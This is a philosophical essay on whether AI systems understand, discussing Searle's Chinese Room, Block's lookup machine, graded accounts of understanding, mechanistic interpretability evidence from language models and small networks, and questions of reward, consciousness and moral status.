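Even if one of these accounts is right and L is about a box, it doesn't follow that the Sokoban agent understands boxes. Most accounts that give content to L also give it to the frog's detector cells, and nobody thinks that a cell in a frog's eye understands flies. People can also produce content they don't understand. A traveller who has memorised the Hungarian for "the last train has gone" without learning what it means can still use it to say something true about a train.

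*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) builds on a philosophical tradition that treats understanding as a grasp of how things are connected. Someone with this grasp can cope with new situations and work out what would happen if things were different. Other philosophers require more, such as a conscious sense of what the words mean.

### The Chinese Room

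Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs to answer questions about stories, and some researchers claimed that these programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980) disputed this claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, such a program answers no, although the story never mentions this.

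Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing and a set of instructions in English. The instructions tell him which symbols to pass out in response to those that come in, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and the symbols he passes out are answers. If the instructions are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know what any of the symbols mean.

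His target was "strong AI", the view that running the right program is enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lays out the reasoning in two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
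3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

Searle also drew the wider conclusion that no program could understand anything just by being the right program. A program handles symbols by their form alone (syntax), but understanding requires knowing what they mean (semantics), and in his view syntax can never be sufficient for semantics.

### Three replies and the step they dispute

The systems reply accepts that the man doesn't understand Chinese but holds that the whole system of man, instructions, scrap paper and stored symbols does. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. The man would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Since nothing in the system would lie outside the man, Searle concluded that the system couldn't understand it either.

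Jack Copeland questioned that last step. Parts of our brains solve the equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves, so something inside a person can have an ability that the person lacks. David Cole imagined people outside the room asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't describe Searle. If a mind produces them, it isn't his, so we can learn little about it from his ignorance of Chinese.

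The second premise is therefore true, but it refutes strong AI only if whatever carries out the instructions is also what is supposed to understand. A defender of strong AI can claim that running the program creates understanding somewhere without claiming that Searle has it. The argument assumes that if he doesn't understand, nothing in the room does.

Searle defended this assumption by pointing out that, at some level of description, his stomach also processes information and runs programs. He saw no principled reason to say that the room understands Chinese but deny that stomachs understand things too. The comparison works against anyone who thinks that running any program is enough for understanding. It is weaker against someone who requires a particular kind of organisation, because a stomach can't answer questions. Searle also complained that the systems reply assumes what it should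 prove. That would be true if the reply were meant to prove that the room understands Chinese, but a critic only has to show that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the room understands it.

The robot reply puts the computer in a body with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and only has more symbols to sort. Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link to the world, and another kind might work. Searle's better point was that accepting the reply means giving up strong AI, because the reply makes understanding depend on more than the program. Many supporters of the reply accept this, as do philosophers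 who hold that content depends on a system's surroundings.

In the brain-simulator reply, a program copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the program with water pipes whose valves he opens and closes in the same pattern, and he found it absurd that he and the pipes together could understand Chinese. He held that the simulation copies the form of the brain's activity without its causal powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that the argument now relies on an intuition about waterworks as well as on what the man operating them would know.

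A different example weakens that intuition. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to signals in exactly the same way, and the person goes on talking as before. Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out in 1980 that, on Searle's view, the person would probably at some stage stop meaning anything by the words, although no listener could notice. Searle allowed that materials other than neurons might support understanding, and called this an empirical question. But he didn't specify which causal powers matter, so researchers can't tell from his view what to look for in a network.

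### A rulebook that nobody wrote

The people who wrote the instructions in Searle's Chinese room presumably knew Chinese, which explains why the answers made sense. Searle thought that any meaning in a computer's symbols exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. But no programmer wrote the rules of a network trained by reward, so the thought experiment is worth repeating with such a network's rules as the instructions.

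Suppose Searle does the calculations for the agent in DoorKey. He receives 147 numbers, multiplies and adds them using a book of weights, and passes out the number of an action. When a score arrives, he uses Williams's formula to change the weights in the book. After millions of rounds, the book contains rules that make a marker in a maze fetch a key and open a door. Searle has worked out every rule from its consequences, but he still doesn't know that there is a key. The second premise is as true as before, so anyone convinced by the original room should be convinced by this one.

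His claim about programmers is weaker, because events in the maze linked a certain pattern of numbers to fetching a key, not a programmer writing a rule with keys in mind.

Several philosophers agree with Searle that Schank's programs don't understand, but disagree that the same is true of neural networks. Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that the Chinese room uses the wrong kind of computation, and Andy Clark argued that understanding depends on a flexible, fine-grained structure that rule-based programs lack. But Searle's water-pipe example already had the structure of a neural network. To resist it, his critics also have to deny that the whole system fails to understand Chinese just because the man operating it does not.

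In reply, Tim Crane suggested that if Searle memorised the rules and then began to act among Chinese people, he would soon realise what the symbols meant. That is plausible, but Searle would be using his own ability to learn, not just following the program. The example supports the idea that action can help give symbols meaning. It doesn't establish that Williams's formula gives a network's symbols meaning in the same way.

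### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), defended a more limited claim, that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, meaning the possession of thought or reason. He imagined a team that lists every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one side's contributions are sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a sentence, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the questioner's next remark, it searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

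The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but we rightly change our opinion of him when we learn how he produces them.

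Block accepted that a machine could have intelligence of its own if its makers gave it ways to learn and solve problems, just as our intelligence is ours even though our parents helped produce it. That answers the objection that a trained network only repeats its designers' thoughts. But learning can also fill a table, as it did when the players with urns built up theirs from successes without a programmer's help. A table with a separate entry for every situation would still use nothing that the situations have in common. Block thought his machine lacked a certain "richness" of processing, though he admitted he couldn't say exactly what this was.

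*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that what matters in his example is the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. But the machine, as Block describes it, can give a sensible reply to every possible remark. A critic who faults its behaviour must therefore point to something other than the quality of the replies, perhaps how they came to exist, and that comes close to accepting Block's conclusion.

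Block estimated that an hour's conversation could go in about $10^{1500}$ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. He needed only the logical possibility of a machine that stored such conversations. A real network, even with trillions of weights, could store only a tiny share of them. If it can sensibly discuss nearly anything, it must be exploiting some regularities, though these may be shallow. Block also described a hybrid with a limited stock of conversations and a set of tricks like ELIZA's, which might converse as well as most people. Researchers need evidence about how a system produces its answers to tell whether it is such a hybrid or has a better grasp of its subject.

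### Understanding as a matter of degree

On a graded view, understanding a subject consists of abilities that a person or machine can have to different extents, such as drawing consequences, handling new cases, explaining, and correcting mistakes. For example, someone may know that a key opens a door without knowing how the lock works, while a locksmith knows more. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) base human understanding on mental models of cause and effect. Their similar list of abilities includes making analogies, reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and experimenting to test a guess. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a common framework for assessing understanding, which people can adapt by varying the questions, answers and explanations.

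Searle agreed that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English well, French less well and German worse still. But he held that he understood no Chinese and that his adding machine had no understanding of addition, and he thought clear cases like these were enough for his argument. The disagreement is therefore about whether a system with many of these abilities can still understand nothing.

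Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey of 480 people who worked on language processing, on whether a model trained only on text could ever, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Fifty-one per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed. Those who disagreed were rejecting a weak claim, since it required only that some possible model have some non-trivial kind of understanding.

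Some researchers doubted that networks understand language, partly because tests designed for people can mislead when applied to networks. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test that gives an argument and asks which of two statements fits it. In one example, the argument is that someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life, and the statements are "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, a language model, did nearly as well as people, but researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they changed the questions to remove such clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

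Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether a network that relied on correlations at an enormous scale might have a new, nonhuman form of understanding. They answer that there may be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems. This idea is useful only if researchers can tell the kinds apart, and evidence from inside networks helps them do so.

### Mechanistic indicators of understanding

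Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding and look for a mechanism behind each. At the first level, a network connects different appearances of the same thing. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. They checked that only this bridge produced the strongest activity, to rule out a direction for bridges or famous landmarks in general. When they held the activity at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

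The second level connects things through facts. Claude 3.5 uses at least two pathways to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The phrase "plays the sport of" makes all sports more likely, while the name strongly promotes basketball and suppresses the alternatives. Beckmann and Queloz also place Othello-GPT at this level, because it updates its record of the board with each move.

At the third level, a network finds a principle that unites many facts. The main example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 55 and 71, the sum is 126, so the answer is 13. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it became almost perfect on sums it had never seen. Training also penalised large weights, which favoured a compact method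 over memorised answers.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method. The network treats each number as a rotation, with 113 making a full circle, so adding two numbers means making one rotation after the other. In simplified form, it gives each possible answer $c$ to the sum of $a$ and $b$ the score

$$S(c)=\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where each $k$ is a speed of rotation. The correct answer scores 1 at every speed. At $k=1$, the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998, which is almost as good as 13. At a speed of 40, it would score −0.61. The network combines five speeds, and only the correct answer does well at all of them.

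This is a large advance on Block's machine, because one compact procedure replaces a table and also covers the missing entries. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the network meets the main conditions that philosophers set for understanding an explanation. But the number 113 is built into the procedure, so the network would need more training to use 114, whereas a person who understood remainders could switch at once. The network has found the principle behind one set of sums, which is much less than understanding arithmetic.

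Large language models are also less tidy than this network. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism to estimate the sum at about 92 and others to work out its final digits, which together give 95. Beckmann and Queloz describe such models as a "motley mix" in which good methods operate alongside memorised answers and shortcuts that sometimes override them. In one model, researchers found a mechanism that correctly handles the logical form of arguments, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument with the absurd premise that all vegetations are institutions than one about apples and fruit.

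People also rely on shortcuts, and many reject valid arguments with silly premises. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from models because they can override their shortcuts and search for simpler explanations. They also argue that a model that has trouble working out a new rule on the spot can still understand principles it learned in training.

### Applying the criteria

The table applies the four abilities to the Sokoban agent and to Claude 3.5 when it adds two numbers.

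| Ability | Sokoban agent | Claude 3.5 adding |
|---|---|---|
| Draw consequences | Extends a route using information about what a push does | Combines a rough size with final digits to get the sum |
| Handle new cases | Solves new boards, but only with the same kinds of objects | Uses mechanisms that can serve many different sums |
| Explain | Has no output for giving an explanation | Can describe a method of adding, though not the one it uses |
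| Correct mistakes | Drops planned routes that run into walls, but may not notice a stuck box | Untested in these experiments |

The agent's lack of explanations is weaker evidence against understanding than it may seem. A dog that finds its way round a fence can't explain the route either, and people can't say how they recognise a face. For the same reason, Claude's false account of how it adds doesn't show that it misunderstands addition. A better test would be whether Claude can explain why a sum is wrong and use that explanation on the next one.

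On the graded view, the agent has some understanding of pushing boxes, because it uses connections between pushes, walls and targets to solve new problems. It lacks the other knowledge people have about boxes, such as that they hold things. The language model covers far more subjects, but a correct answer on any one of them doesn't show whether the model used a good method or a poor one.

Keyon Vafa draws a more negative conclusion from similar facts. He told the Harvard Gazette in July 2025 that language models can correctly say how to stack a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and grass, a question they have presumably never seen, which suggests some grasp of physics. But he argues that models memorise countless rules and apply them as best they can, and he reserves "understand" for systems that reliably show a consistent model of the world. Beckmann and Queloz accept much of the same evidence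 of disorder but still speak of understanding where they find a unifying mechanism. They and Vafa disagree mostly about how consistent a system has to be to count as understanding.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the debate, also says that whether models understand depends on the account of understanding, since they may fall short on accounts that require satisfactory internal representations and world models. It advises researchers to be careful when applying human terms to AI, and cites critics who think that such terms promote pseudoscience or exaggerate what AI can do. This advice is easier to follow when researchers specify what is understood, because they can test the claim that "the agent understands that walls stop boxes" but not the claim that "the agent understands".

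### Experience, a body and something at stake

Many people think a list of abilities leaves out the most important part of understanding. The philosopher Cheryl Chen told the Harvard Gazette that someone who says "It's raining" has felt rain on the skin and perhaps the frustration of having forgotten an umbrella. In her view, genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT isn't. Stevan Harnad, who proposed connecting symbols with the senses, now argues that even a robot with such connections would lack the feeling of understanding.

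The best argument for this view comes from words for sensations. Mitchell and Krakauer report the example of a tickle. A language model can connect "tickle" with "laugh", "feather" and "stop it", but it has never felt one, and understanding a tickle means connecting the word with the sensation, not with another word. More text wouldn't help, since even someone who had read everything about tickling would surely learn something from being tickled for the first time.

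But most concepts aren't like "tickle". Nobody has felt a prime number or a quark, and people understand them through their connections with other things. The argument therefore supports a limit on what a network without sensations can understand, but doesn't settle whether it can understand anything within that limit. The rain in Chen's example is an intermediate case, because a person who had never been in the rain would lack part of what we know about it but could still understand why the river rose.

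Harnad's point applies to all concepts, so it needs a different answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes someone who is asked for the sum of 5 and 7 and correctly answers 12, but whose conscious experience is of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If this person kept answering questions about sums correctly, it would be odd to say that they had misunderstood them all. The feeling of understanding therefore seems to be separate from the ability. A follower of Searle can reply that this person merely has the wrong experience, and that an answer given without any experience would still be empty.

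A body helps in a more practical way by letting a learner act and find out what its signals do. The reward-trained agents have this advantage over a model that only reads, even though their worlds are simulated. Having a stake in the outcome is a separate matter. An animal that must find food has a reason to care whether it is right, which may be part of having a point of view. But people also understand crossword clues and other people's tax forms, where being wrong may not affect them. Those who think understanding requires a stake can reply that these people have stakes elsewhere in their lives. The requirement then concerns what kind of being can understand at all.

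### Why reward isn't pleasure

Reward does not necessarily give an agent a stake of this kind. In Williams's formula, a reward is a number that helps determine how much the weights change. The small vehicle doesn't even receive it as an input. In its first trial, a rewarded turn and an unrewarded one led to exactly the same weights, so nothing in the vehicle could show afterwards whether the turn had been rewarded.

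The designer could also relabel the rewards without affecting the vehicle. Rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of 0.5 give the same values of $r-b$, 0.5 and −0.5, as rewards of 0 and −1 with a baseline of −0.5. Both vehicles would go through the same activations, updates and turns. If positive reward were pleasure and negative reward were pain, the first vehicle would feel only pleasure and the second only pain, even though they differ only in the numbers the designer assigned.

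Relabelling doesn't change $r-b$, the amount by which a reward exceeds the baseline, so someone could instead identify pleasure with this difference. But a thermostat also compares a temperature with a target, and nobody considers the difference a feeling. Trained agents can usually also run without any reward, so on this theory they would feel no pleasure even while playing at their best. Pleasure may well help to reinforce behaviour in animals, but that gives no reason to think that everything that reinforces behaviour is pleasant.

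### Consciousness and moral status

Researchers also can't infer that a network is conscious from finding a mechanism it uses for addition. If Searle was right that understanding involves consciousness, the mechanism can't establish that the network understands addition, because someone would first have to show that the network has experiences. If he was wrong, the network could understand addition without experiencing anything.

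A lack of language understanding does not imply a lack of consciousness either. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry mentions the possibility of a robot with the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog but no understanding of language. Such a robot might fail every test in this field and still be able to suffer.

Whether a network understands could matter for its moral status, which a being has if its interests count for its own sake. Many philosophers base moral status mainly on the capacity to suffer or have good and bad experiences. A newborn baby has moral status despite understanding almost nothing, and a network that adds perfectly may still lack it. Other philosophers give weight to having preferences or being able to reason, so for them evidence of understanding could count. They would still have to show that a network's goals are interests of its own, and a high score at Sokoban doesn't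 show that losing is bad for the agent.
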